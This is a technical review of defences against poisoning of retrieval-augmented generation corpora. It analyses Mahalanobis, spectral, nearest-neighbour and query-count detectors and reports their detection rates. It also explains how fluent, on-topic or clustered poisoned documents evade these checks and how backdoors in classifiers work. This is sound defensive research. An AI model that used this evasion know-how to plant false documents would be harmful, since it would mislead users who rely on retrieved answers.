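The measurements used questions from MedQA, with added texts of varying length and similarity to the question. On Contriever, the inner product of a question with itself averaged 2.95, and the added text changed it by 0.05 to 0.13, or less than 5%. On MedCPT, it averaged 88.8 and changed by 0.42 to 1.64, or less than 2%.

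The published angles don't fit these figures. The average angle between the shift and the question was between 92° and 99° in every test. An angle above 90° means a negative inner product, but the published average inner products are all positive. A few large positive values could outweigh many small negative ones, but the spread of the figures is small, so a sign error is more likely. The changes are small either way, so the explanation still holds for retrievers that rank by inner product.

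The argument is less convincing for similarity measures other than the inner product. If $v$ is as long as $q$ and perpendicular to it, the inner product stays the same, but the cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.71. Under Euclidean distance, the document is $\|v\|$ away from the question whatever direction $v$ points in. This matters for SPECTER, because Xiong and colleagues' system ranks SPECTER's results by Euclidean distance. Xian and colleagues define similarity as the inner product throughout and publish no angles for SPECTER.

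The other reason is that clean documents offer little competition. Xian and colleagues compared questions with their five best clean matches from the textbooks.

| Retriever | Angle between question and clean match | Inner product with clean match, as a share of the question's with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 69° to 72° | 15% to 28% |
| MedCPT | 41° to 53° | 45% to 69% |

Two random batches of MedQA questions were also about 70° apart, so by this measure a textbook passage that Contriever retrieves is no closer to its question than an unrelated question might be.

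With such a wide margin, a planted document that kept 95% of its similarity to the question would almost never be outranked. But on Contriever, the attack failed for 40% of BioASQ questions. Those planted documents must have lost roughly three quarters of their similarity, far more than a perpendicular shift would remove. Xian and colleagues tested the perpendicular-shift property on MedQA, where the attack nearly always worked. The property probably holds for long questions and often fails for short ones.

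MedCPT raises a further difficulty because it has one encoder for questions and another for documents, as Jin and colleagues describe, whereas Xian and colleagues write a single function for both. A planted document passes through the document encoder, so its inner product with the question needn't equal $\|q\|^2$, even if the two texts are identical.

### From right angles to the Mahalanobis distance

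Xian and colleagues then argue that planted documents should stand out from clean ones. A planted document stays near its question, and clean documents are nearly perpendicular to the question, so the planted document should also be nearly perpendicular to the clean ones. They therefore try a distance that accounts for the distribution of the data.

The argument has two gaps. Clean matches on MedCPT were 41° to 53° from their questions, far from perpendicular. Even at 90°, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the shift $v$ and a clean document can both be perpendicular to $q$ and still point the same way. Adding the text would then move the planted document towards the clean ones.

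Suppose the conclusion is true anyway. It would then help the L2-distance check as well. The squared distance of a document from the clean mean $\mu$ is

$$\|x-\mu\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|\mu\|^2-2x^\top\mu .$$

For clean documents, $x^\top\mu$ averages $\|\mu\|^2$, while for a document perpendicular to all of them it is zero. A planted document of this kind with ordinary length would therefore have a squared distance from $\mu$ that is $2\|\mu\|^2$ greater than the clean average. The L2 check should detect this difference if $\mu$ is far from the origin. If $\mu$ is near the origin, clean documents are on average perpendicular to one another, so the planted one isn't unusual in this respect.

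A displacement along directions in which clean documents hardly vary would favour the Mahalanobis distance. The gap between a question and its clean matches may well lie along such directions, but the angles don't establish this.

### The check, step by step

The defender first computes the mean $\mu$ and the sample covariance matrix $S$ of the embeddings in the reference set. The next step is shrinkage:

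$$\Sigma_\beta=(1-\beta)\,S+\beta\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}S}{d}\,I ,\qquad 0<\beta<1 .$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}S/d$ is the average variance per direction. Shrinkage keeps the eigenvectors of $S$ and its total variance, but pulls every eigenvalue towards the average. This adds variance in directions where the sample happens to have little or none, so the matrix can be inverted. Xian and colleagues chose $\beta$ by cross-validation, trying several values on parts of the data held back from the fit.

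Each document then gets the score

$$s(x)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma_\beta^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

and the check flags it if the score is above the 95th percentile of the scores of the reference documents.

### The detection rates

| Retriever | Norm check | Mahalanobis check with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| MedCPT | below 50% | above 98% |
| SPECTER | below 50% | above 98% |
| Contriever | above 95% | about the same as the norm check |

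The pattern was the same in all three collections. The plots cover three of the five kinds of planted text, and Xian and colleagues say the results for the other two were similar. They also ran the Mahalanobis check on Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack and caught more than 95% of its documents.

They suggest that the norm check works on Contriever because that retriever gives longer texts longer embeddings, and the planted documents differed in length from the clean ones. Their measurements point to another explanation. Dividing the average inner products by the question's length and the cosine of the angle gives clean textbook passages an embedding length of about 1.5 to 1.6. The questions have embedding lengths of about 1.9 to 3.4, although in four of the five sets they are much shorter texts than the passages. If the added text causes a perpendicular shift, then

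$$\|x\|^2=\|q\|^2+\|v\|^2 ,$$

so a planted document's embedding is at least as long as its question's, and longer than that of a typical clean passage. The norm check may be detecting a length that the planted documents inherit from the questions.

In the same calculation for MedCPT, questions also have longer embeddings (9.6 to 11.9) than clean passages (8.6 to 8.9). But MedCPT uses its document encoder for the planted documents, so their embeddings won't necessarily be as long as the question's. That could be why the norm check fails for MedCPT.

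The result on Contriever doesn't hold in other settings. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the norm check appears to have flagged nothing on the same retriever, even though some of the attacks resembled this one. Xian and colleagues learned their clean range only from documents on the protected medical questions, which probably made the difference in length easier to detect. On Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* found that a norm check removed hardly any poisoned documents.

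### Was the isotropy assumption to blame?

Unlike the norm check, the Mahalanobis check measures distance from the clean mean instead of the origin and rescales each direction by its variance. Only the rescaling relates to isotropy, so a fair test would compare the Mahalanobis check with the L2-distance check, which also measures from the mean but doesn't rescale. Xian and colleagues plotted the L2 distances for clean and planted documents from the textbook collection and report seeing no clear separation. They give no detection rate and don't report how unequal the variances were.

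Xian and colleagues came close to the missing comparison by varying $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 gradually turns the covariance-based check into the L2-distance check, because $\Sigma_\beta$ is a multiple of the identity matrix at $\beta=1$. They tried six values from 0.001 to 0.2. Detection fell from 99% to 97% or 98% on the textbooks, and from 99% to 95% or 96% on PubMed.

They attribute the fall to the loss of information about the data's shape, and that explanation does predict a fall. But the standard errors go up to 8 percentage points, twice the largest fall. More importantly, 0.2 is still very close to the Mahalanobis end of the range. The hypothetical 768-dimensional space with 8 directions of variance 100 and 760 of variance 1 shows this. The table assumes that the defender knows the true covariance matrix and that a document moves by 10 along a low-variance direction.

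| $\beta$ | Variance used for a wide direction | Variance used for a narrow direction | Rise in score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Mahalanobis) | 100 | 1 | 2.55 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 1.21 | 2.54 |
| 0.5 | 51.0 | 1.52 | 2.45 |
| 0.9 | 11.8 | 1.93 | 1.32 |
| 1 (L2 distance) | 2.03 | 2.03 | 0.25 |

The check loses almost nothing up to $\beta=0.5$, and nearly half of the total loss comes after 0.9. We therefore can't tell from high detection at 0.2 whether an L2 check would fail completely or work nearly as well. Running the same experiment at 0.5, 0.9 and 1 would have answered this for these documents and taken very little extra work.

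Anisotropy is still a plausible explanation. Current retrievers produce anisotropic embeddings, and with such embeddings we would expect an L2 check to fail where a Mahalanobis check succeeds.

### False positives and the reference set

The threshold is set to flag about 5% of the reference documents. At that rate, screening the two million PubMed abstracts would produce about 100,000 false alarms. But the rate for new clean documents could be much higher, because Xian and colleagues fitted the covariance matrix and set the threshold on the same documents. They report no false-positive rate for clean documents outside the reference set.

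Shrinkage doesn't remove this problem if the reference set is small. Suppose the set has 500 documents and clean data have a variance of 1 in all 768 directions. The 500 documents have no variance in 269 of those directions. With $\beta=0.01$, the check gives each of these a variance of about 0.01, which multiplies squared deviations there by 100. A new clean document deviates in those directions and scores about 27,000, while the reference documents don't and score about 500 on average.

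Such a check would flag every new document, so its 100% detection rate would be meaningless. The effect is smaller for real embeddings, which vary very little in many directions, and a larger reference set would also reduce it. Even so, the study's highest detection rates came at the smallest values of $\beta$, where overfitting is worst. Scoring a few thousand held-back clean documents would show how much of the 99% detection rate is due to overfitting.

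The planted texts may also have been unusually easy to tell apart from clean ones. Some, such as a student's phone number, false claims about two novelists and a false account of a Dutch national holiday, do not belong in a medical textbook. The invented diagnoses are closer to what someone attacking a medical system would want to plant. Xian and colleagues say that detection did not depend much on the kind of text, and the result for PoisonedRAG is somewhat reassuring because PoisonedRAG's false passages do address the question. But all of these documents also resembled questions, which are rare in textbooks and abstracts. The same documents might not stand out in a medical forum, where questions are common.

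Xian and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only medical question answering and that their check protects only a chosen set of questions. A defender needs clean documents for each of those questions in advance. That is feasible for a hospital with a fixed list of common enquiries, but hard for a general search service, where a clean document on a new subject could score highly because nothing in the reference set resembles it.

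They also didn't test an adaptive attack, in which the attacker tries to keep the Mahalanobis score low. The 98% is therefore a detection rate for attackers who don't know about the check or don't try to avoid it. Koh and colleagues' filters for training sets also worked well until someone designed attacks against them.

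## Which measures take account of density, and what does each assume?

Four families of scores account for how clean data is spread, and the Mahalanobis check that Xian and colleagues used belongs to one of them. Each family works only if a particular assumption about clean or poisoned documents holds.

| Family | A document is suspicious if | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | it lies many standard deviations from the mean | Clean data form one ellipsoidal cloud, or several of the same shape |
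| Spectral scores | it lies far out along a direction in which the data vary unusually much | There are many poisoned items, displaced in similar directions |
| Local scores | it has no close neighbours | The reference set covers every subject that clean documents discuss |
| Reverse-neighbour counts | it would appear in the results for too many queries | Each poisoned document targets many queries |

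Most tests of the first three families used images. These tests show how the scores behave on the anisotropic vectors inside neural networks, but not how many poisoned documents the scores would catch.

### Mahalanobis distance with one mean or several

A single mean suits a collection badly if its documents form several separate clusters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, dealt with this problem for image classifiers. They computed a separate mean $\mu_c$ for each class of image, subtracted from each image's vector the mean of its class, and estimated one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all the deviations together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

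$$s(x)=\min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c).$$

The measure used by Lee and colleagues treats every class as a normal distribution with the same covariance. They justify this assumption by showing that such distributions give the same formula for class probabilities as the last layer of an ordinary classifier. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because other distributions give the same formula.

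They tested the score on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by showing it pictures of house numbers. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the score detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the classifier's confidence. Altering each image slightly before scoring it and combining scores from several layers of the network raised the figure to 96.4%. A defender who has only a document's final embedding can't use either addition.

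Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted that classes really share a covariance matrix and asked why the score works anyway. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$,

$$D(x)^2=\sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the deviation from the mean along the $i$-th eigenvector and $\lambda_i$ is the variance there. They could therefore leave out some directions and see what happened. The table gives their results on the same task as AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random ordinary one.

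| Score | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one mean per class | 93.9 |
| Mahalanobis, one overall mean | 93.9 |
| Mahalanobis per class, only the 9 directions of highest variance | 88.1 |
| Mahalanobis per class, only the other 503 directions | 94.1 |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 89.3 |

The nine directions of highest variance were enough to classify the photographs as accurately as all 512, but they contributed nothing to detection. Detection relied on directions in which ordinary images hardly vary, which Euclidean distance underweights. Even so, Euclidean distance was less than five points behind. Using a separate mean for each class made no difference here, which is useful for document collections because they seldom have class labels.

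Müller and Hein correct for vector lengths that vary too much by scaling every vector to length 1 before estimating the means and the covariance. Across 44 image models, this cut the average share of unfamiliar images that the check missed from 42.5% to 34.9%, with the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images. Results got slightly worse for three models. For the only model labelled as contrastively trained, the share missed fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Most retrievers also learn by contrastive training, so the scaling is worth trying on them, though one image model is weak evidence.

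Scaling also spread the false alarms more evenly. For one model, the wrongly flagged images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after. In a document collection, a shared covariance matrix could similarly concentrate false alarms in the subjects whose documents vary most. But scaling discards length, which was the clearest sign of poisoning on Contriever. A defender whose retriever ranks by inner product could also run a separate norm check.

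### Estimating the covariance matrix

Without shrinkage, a covariance matrix estimated from too few documents has no inverse. The deviations of $n$ documents from their mean add up to zero, so they span at most $n-1$ dimensions, and the estimated variance is zero in any direction orthogonal to all of them.

Having more documents than dimensions isn't always enough either, as the earlier example with 2,000 reference documents showed. For normally distributed data in $d$ dimensions, the squared distance of a new clean document is too large on average by a factor of about

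$$\frac{n-1}{n-d-2}.$$

To keep this error below 5%, a defender needs about 16,000 reference documents in 768 dimensions and about 86,000 in 4,096. Estimating a separate matrix for each of 50 topics would take 50 times as many, so it makes sense to pool the deviations, as Lee and colleagues did. Shrinkage and projection onto fewer dimensions also reduce the number needed.

More documents don't help if some of them are poisoned. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the reference set is poisoned, with every poisoned document displaced from the clean ones in the same way. Let $m$ be the squared length of this displacement, measured with the true clean covariance. The poison pulls the mean towards itself and raises the variance along its own direction, so the displacement adds only

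$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2\,m}{1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,m}<\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

to a poisoned document's squared distance, however large $m$ is.

With 3% poison, the limit is about 32. In 768 dimensions, the squared distances of clean documents have a standard deviation of about 39, so even extremely distant poison would barely stand out. With five poisoned documents in a reference set of 2,000, the limit is 399, or about ten standard deviations. A few overlooked documents do little harm to the check, but a few per cent of poison can distort the covariance estimate enough to go undetected. Because of this problem, defences for training sets began to use robust covariance estimates, which are meant to describe only the clean data.

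### Spectral scores for poisoned training sets

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, defended image classifiers against backdoors. In such an attack, some training images carry a small mark, such as one coloured pixel, together with a false label. The trained network then gives that label to any image with the mark. The defender doesn't need a clean reference set. The defence trains the network on all the data, takes the vectors that it produces for one label, subtracts their mean and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each image gets the score

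$$\tau(x)=\big((x-\mu)^\top v\big)^2 .$$

The defender removes 1.5 times as many images as the largest number thought to be poisoned, starting with the highest-scoring, and then retrains the network.

The method relies on the poison being numerous and distant enough to create the direction $v$. Tran and colleagues prove that it works if the squared distance between the clean and poisoned means is at least $6\sigma^2/\epsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction and $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share. To meet this condition, the means must be about 11$\sigma$ apart with 5% poison, and about 1,800$\sigma$ apart with five poisoned documents in a collection of 2.7 million.

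On CIFAR-10, the filter usually removed all or nearly all of the 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a label's 5,000 clean ones. In the worst case on the main network, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained. Even then, the backdoor worked on only 2% of marked test images after retraining, down from 74%. Filtering by vector length would have worked poorly, because the vectors of clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially in length.

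The proof measures distance in units of the largest variance, which makes the method sensitive to anisotropy. In the hypothetical 768-dimensional space with eight directions of variance 100 and 760 of variance 1, suppose 3% of the points are poison, at a distance of 28 along a low-variance direction. They raise the variance there from 1 to about 24, which is still far below 100, so the method uses one of the eight high-variance directions instead and discards clean points.

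Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, saw the same failure in practice. In one test with 125 poisoned images, the backdoor worked 63% of the time with no defence and 83% of the time after Tran and colleagues' filter. Their own method whitens the data first, so that the poison's extra variance stands out. It has four steps:

1. Project the vectors onto the $k$ directions of highest variance.
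2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data with a robust estimator, which limits the influence of outliers.
3. Whiten all the vectors, clean and poisoned, with these estimates.
4. Score each whitened vector $h$ and remove the highest-scoring images.

The score gives more weight to directions that still have extra variance after whitening:

$$\tau(h)=\frac{h^\top Q\,h}{\operatorname{tr}Q},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\tilde\Sigma-I}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|-1}\right).$$

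Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the whitened vectors and $\|\tilde\Sigma\|$ is its largest eigenvalue. At $\alpha=0$, all directions count equally and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches Tran and colleagues' score on whitened data, which uses only one direction. Hayase and colleagues set $\alpha=4$, which gives the direction with the most extra variance about 55 times the weight of a direction with none. In a test with 250 poisoned images of two kinds, 69 remained at $\alpha=0$, 30 at $\alpha=4$ and 97 when only the top direction counted.

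They also tested what each step contributes. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each version removed, combined across six attacks, each run with three amounts of poison.

| Version | 500 poisoned images | 250 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No whitening | 70% | 43% | 11% |
| Whitening with the ordinary covariance | 88% | 69% | 54% |
| Whitening with the robust covariance | 99% | 99% | 99% |

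An ordinary covariance matrix is computed from all the data, including the poisoned embeddings. Whitening with it gives every direction a variance of 1, including the direction of the poison, so the score has no high-variance direction to emphasise.

Robust estimation needs a lot of data. The proof that it works assumes that clean data are normally distributed and that the number of samples is at least of the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\epsilon$ is the poisoned fraction. Hayase and colleagues had 5,000 clean images per label and 4,096 dimensions, so they projected the data onto fewer dimensions first. Even with 20 dimensions and 5% poison, the expression comes to 160,000, so the support for their results is more experimental than theoretical. The results also depend on how many dimensions are kept. Keeping 20 removed none of the poison in at least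 one attack, and keeping 100 removed only 4% in at least one. Their automatic choice always removed at least 87%. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later proved a guarantee for a defence built on SPECTRE, but only in a simplified setting.

Neither spectral signatures nor SPECTRE is reliable against every backdoor. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that spectral signatures found none of its poisoned images in most tests. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that SPECTRE's accuracy on one dataset never exceeded 50%.

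Corpus poisoning is a harder setting for both. Training a network on backdoored images tends to make the mark prominent in its vectors, because the mark predicts the label, and Tran and colleagues' method depends on this. A retriever has never trained on the planted documents, so training has not exaggerated their differences from clean ones. The poison is also usually a tiny share of the collection, but it may be the majority of the few documents retrieved for one question, and the proofs assume that it is not.

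### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A local score needs no overall mean or covariance matrix. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale all vectors to length 1 and measure the Euclidean distance $r_k(x)$ from a new vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the same procedure. The distance works as a measure of density because a ball of radius $r_k$ around $x$ contains $k$ of the $n$ reference vectors, so the density there is roughly

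$$\hat p(x)=\frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r_k(x)^d},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. A larger $r_k$ means a lower density.

The long, thin cloud in two dimensions shows how this check differs from distance to the mean. With 100,000 dots in the reference set, $k=10$ and unscaled vectors, the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour is about 0.13 for the document beside the cloud, 0.016 for the document inside it and 0.043 for the document near its tip. If the threshold is the 95th percentile for clean dots, about 0.063, the check flags only the document beside the cloud, as the Mahalanobis check did. The neighbour check would also work on a curved cloud or several separate clouds, which a single ellipse would fit badly.

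The example works because the reference set is dense. With fewer documents, the ball around $x$ has to be larger and may become wider than the cloud. The score then treats all directions alike over a region where clean data are spread unevenly. It requires no assumption about the shape of the whole cloud, but it still uses Euclidean distance within each neighbourhood.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on a CIFAR-10 classifier with five sets of unfamiliar images. With the threshold at 95%, neighbour distance missed 29% of them on average, and Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. Mahalanobis distance missed fewer images on three of the five sets, but its average was higher because it missed 68% and 84% of the other two, compared with 19% and 48% for neighbour distance.

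In Müller and Hein's larger comparison of 44 models, however, neighbour distance missed 48.9% of unfamiliar images, more than Mahalanobis distance did with or without scaling. The vectors in Sun and colleagues' study failed a formal test of normality, so a poor fit to the normal distribution doesn't by itself make Mahalanobis distance the worse choice. Given these results, a defender has to test both measures on their own retriever.

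The defender has to store every reference vector and search through them. A RAG system already has an index for finding near neighbours quickly, which reduces the extra work. A more serious problem is that any poison in the reference set can make new poison nearby look normal. Koh and colleagues found that tight clusters of poisoned points evaded their k-NN filter in this way.

### Scores that adjust to each neighbourhood

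A single threshold on neighbour distance is more likely to flag ordinary documents in subjects with few documents. Suppose a document's tenth neighbour is typically 0.4 away in a well-covered subject and 0.8 away in an obscure one. A threshold of 0.9 accommodates the obscure subject, but it also lets through a document in the well-covered subject whose tenth neighbour is 0.7 away, even though that document is unusually isolated for its surroundings.

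The local outlier factor corrects for this. In simplified form, it divides a document's neighbour distance by the average neighbour distance of its neighbours. The document above scores 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, while a typical document in either subject scores about 1. The measure assumes that density changes gradually, so that the neighbours are a fair standard of comparison. A document at the edge of a very dense group, such as a set of near-identical forms, can get a misleadingly high score.

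Källman and Sjödahl (2026), in *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*, tested two related methods on Swedish public-sector documents. HDBSCAN groups points that lie in dense regions and leaves isolated ones ungrouped. Isolation Forest divides the data with random cuts and flags points that take only a few cuts to separate from the rest. The planted texts contained hidden instructions for the language model or hate speech. Classifiers that read the text did best, with an F1 score of 0.592 for hidden instructions in one agency's documents. Using the embedding methods first to choose which texts the classifiers read saved time but caught fewer planted texts.

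A local Mahalanobis distance estimates the mean and covariance matrix from a document's neighbours alone, so it can account for data whose direction of greatest spread varies from place to place. But 50 neighbours span at most 49 of 768 directions, leaving 719 with no measured variance. Shrinkage assigns the same small variance to all 719, so in most directions the score is still a Euclidean distance.

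A defender can also apply spectral analysis to the similarities between retrieved documents. Suppose a system retrieves ten documents, five of them poisoned. Each pair of poisoned documents has a cosine similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has 0.5. If we subtract 0.5 from every entry in the similarity matrix, the resulting matrix has a largest eigenvalue of 2.1 and a next largest of 0.5. The eigenvector for 2.1 has equal entries for the five poisoned documents and zeros for the clean ones.

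These two scores should catch different attacks. Spectral analysis can detect poisoned documents only when several resemble one another, and it would also flag five clean copies of the same news story. A local Mahalanobis distance can catch a single odd document, but it becomes less sensitive if most of the document's neighbours are poisoned too.

### Counting the queries that would retrieve a document

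In high-dimensional spaces, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others. An attacker who wants one document to appear for many queries has to create a hub, so a defender can look for one by counting how many queries would retrieve each document.

Chang, Habler and Narajala, of Cisco, describe a tool that scans an existing collection in this way. It measures how far a document's count lies above the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a count from the median). They avoid the mean and standard deviation because extreme counts from poisoned documents would distort both. The tool also checks whether a document appears for queries on unrelated subjects and whether it keeps appearing when the queries change slightly.

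Pathak and Sharma apply the count before a document enters the collection. Their gate keeps a set of $M$ sentinel queries, which stand in for the queries that users might ask. For each sentinel $q_j$, it stores the similarity $\tau_j$ of the tenth-best document in the collection. A new document $x$ would enter the top ten if its similarity to $q_j$ were higher than that, so its score is

$$h(x)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\big[x^\top q_j>\tau_j\big],$$

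the share of sentinels that would retrieve it. Density enters through $\tau_j$. Where clean documents crowd around a query, the tenth-best match is very close, and a new document has to be closer still.

The main test used 5,571 sentinels and 100,000 documents, mostly on finance and biomedicine. The threshold, set to flag 1% of a separate set of clean documents, was 0.0007, so the gate held back any document that entered the top ten for more than about four sentinels.

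The gate caught every hub meant to appear for queries in general. At the setting chosen in advance, it also caught every hub aimed at a single topic, and at other settings where the attack still worked, it caught at least 92.5% of them. These attacks placed vectors directly in the embedding space, which a real attacker can't do. When Pathak and Sharma turned the vectors into text, the gate caught 91% on average over five runs (range 79% to 100%).

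| Clean documents | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Random documents from the collection | 1.2% |
| Definitions and overviews from the collection | 1.1% |
| Simple English Wikipedia passages | 0% |
| Natural hubs, the 1% of documents retrieved most often | 86% |

The false-positive rate is only about 1%, but most of the false alarms are documents that users retrieve most often. The last row shows that 86% of natural hubs are flagged. Natural hubs are 1% of the collection, so they account for roughly 0.9 of the 1.2 percentage points in the first row. Pathak and Sharma conclude that the count can't distinguish natural hubs from malicious ones and suggest checking where the flagged documents came from. Chang and colleagues recommend scanning the flagged documents for malicious content.

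The gate took 0.9 milliseconds to score a document and update the stored similarities, about 3% of the time needed to add a document. Its larger requirement is realistic sentinels, because it can't detect a document that targets queries unlike any of them. It also assumes that the attacker wants to affect many queries, and Pathak and Sharma exclude attacks on a single question from their study.

### Would separate thresholds for each topic help?

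Chang and colleagues' tool can count separately within each topic, because an attacker might dominate one topic without standing out overall. Pathak and Sharma tested this idea and found no reliable benefit. In their main comparison, per-topic scoring caught no more hubs than the global gate on any of five retrievers. Against attacks turned into text, it caught 85%, and the global gate caught 91%. On MiniLM, per-topic scoring also flagged 33% of clean definitions and overviews.

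They link the result to anisotropy, here meaning that the embeddings' mean is far from the origin. If queries on different topics point in broadly the same direction, a document that moves closer to one topic's queries also moves closer to the others. It therefore can't become prominent in one topic and stay inconspicuous elsewhere.

If per-topic scores add nothing because topics share a direction, they should help most on MiniLM, where topics share a direction least. They didn't help there either, but this isn't strong evidence against the explanation, because the global gate already caught every topic hub on MiniLM and left nothing to improve. E5-large is a more informative case because the global gate caught only 58% of its topic hubs. It had the strongest shared direction, and per-topic scores still added nothing, as the explanation predicts. A shared direction may therefore make separate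 thresholds unnecessary without making the global threshold effective.

The exception was a narrow collection of COVID-19 papers with only 50 queries, where a hub could dominate the results on its subject and still pass both versions of the gate. If half of those queries were sentinels, as in the main test, a hub that reached a fifth of the sentinels would appear in only five top-ten lists, barely more than the gate allows any document.

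## Which poisoned documents escape density-aware checks too?

A fluent, on-topic poisoned document can escape a density-aware check because it lies among clean documents. A group of poisoned documents can escape because they lie close together and make their own region look dense. All outlier scores rely on poison being rare and isolated in the set of documents the defender measures, and each of these cases breaks part of that assumption.

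Poisoned documents can be rare in the collection but still make up most of the few documents retrieved for one question. Yet some current detectors look for outliers among those few. *Trustworthy RAG* does this on the assumption that attackers will insert "semantically deviant passages".

### Fluent documents on the right subject

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) compared how well several checks detect four attacks that plant one document per question, mainly using Contriever as the retriever. The table orders the attacks by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's wording is for a language model to predict. Ordinary Wikipedia passages in the test collection had an average perplexity of 28. The other columns give the percentage of planted documents that each check detected.

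| Attack | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Perplexity above 50 | GPT-4 reading the text | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 847 | 72.4 | 94.2 | 89.3 | 67.8 |
| PoisonedRAG | 413 | 58.9 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 52.3 |
| GASLITE | 39 | 38.4 | 12.3 | 24.6 | 41.7 |
| SilentRetrieval | 32 | 31.6 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 34.2 |

Every check did worse as the planted text became more natural. Mahalanobis distance doesn't measure fluency, so its worse performance suggests that gibberish tends to land in unusual parts of the embedding space and fluent text on the right subject mostly doesn't. SilentRetrieval's documents stayed among clean ones but still reached the top ten for 85% of questions, and the language model's output supported the attacker's answer for 57.5%.

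Qian gives no threshold, reference set or false-positive rate for the Mahalanobis check, so the individual detection rates are hard to interpret. Suppose clean and poisoned scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. If the check flagged 5% of clean documents and 31.6% of poisoned ones, a random poisoned document would score higher than a random clean one about 80% of the time. If it flagged 20% of clean documents instead, that figure would be about 60%, and if it flagged 31.6%, the check would do no better than chance. The decline in detection across the four attacks is more informative, provided the threshold stayed the same.

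The perplexity check has an estimated false-positive rate of slightly under 5%, because its threshold of 50 is just above the 95th percentile of clean Wikipedia passages, 48.6. Its detection rate of 8.7% is therefore not much better than chance. Qian's human raters found 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's documents suspicious, compared with 7.3% of clean documents, but the difference was not statistically significant.

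The Mahalanobis check detected more of the last two attacks than the perplexity check did, but we can't fairly compare their robustness without the Mahalanobis check's false-positive rate. Qian's attack was also designed to keep perplexity low, without considering Mahalanobis distance, so an attacker who considered both might do better.

Xian and colleagues caught more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's documents with a Mahalanobis check, compared with 58.9% in Qian's test. Xian's medical collections and specially chosen reference set could explain the gap, and so could a stricter threshold in Qian's test.

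### Can embeddings separate a false answer from a true one?

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* argues that embeddings alone are a poor basis for detection because poisoned documents and relevant clean ones both lie close to the question. A check that removes documents for being close to the question may therefore remove the ones users need.

The paper illustrates this by plotting 100 questions, with the five most relevant clean and poisoned documents for each, along the two directions of highest variance. The plot is not conclusive because it leaves out the directions of low variance, where Kamoi and Kobayashi found almost all the useful differences for images. Xian and colleagues' results suggest that documents can also be close to a question without being close to one another.

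The argument is much stronger when a poisoned document differs from a clean one only in its claim. In an example from *GuardRAG*, a user asks which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, and the system retrieves ten documents. Five poisoned documents give the answer as Montgomery County, four clean ones indicate the correct answer, Lehigh County, and the tenth is an apartment listing. GuardRAG's clustering algorithm grouped the first nine together and removed them all, leaving only the listing. The language model still answered correctly, presumably from memory.

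An embedding model is likely to place those nine documents together because they are all about the location of the same town, and the model is not trained to separate true statements from false ones. A more accurate covariance matrix would not help if changing the county's name barely changes the embedding.

The GMTP method instead finds the words that contribute most to a document's similarity to the question, hides them one at a time, and measures how well a language model can guess them. Words that an attacker chose to raise the similarity tend to be hard to guess. With Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents in all three attacks tested. One of those attacks produced fairly fluent text, and a perplexity filter caught only 21% to 62% of it. A document can therefore be fluent on average and still contain a few improbable words that matter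 for retrieval.

The GMTP paper acknowledges that the method may miss a falsehood written naturally, without any adjustment to match a question, but does not test this case. An attacker who writes this way can't be sure that the system will retrieve the document, but the passages about Macungie show that plain false statements can rank alongside true ones.

### When the poisoned documents outnumber their neighbours

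Poisoned documents that support the same answer usually lie closer to one another than to clean documents, as they did in 896 of GuardRAG's 900 cases. The distances used for that count also show how such groups would affect an outlier score. The table gives average Euclidean distances between retrieved documents whose embeddings have length 1.

| Attack and dataset | Between poisoned documents | Between clean documents | From poisoned to clean |
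|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box, HotpotQA | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box, MS MARCO | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
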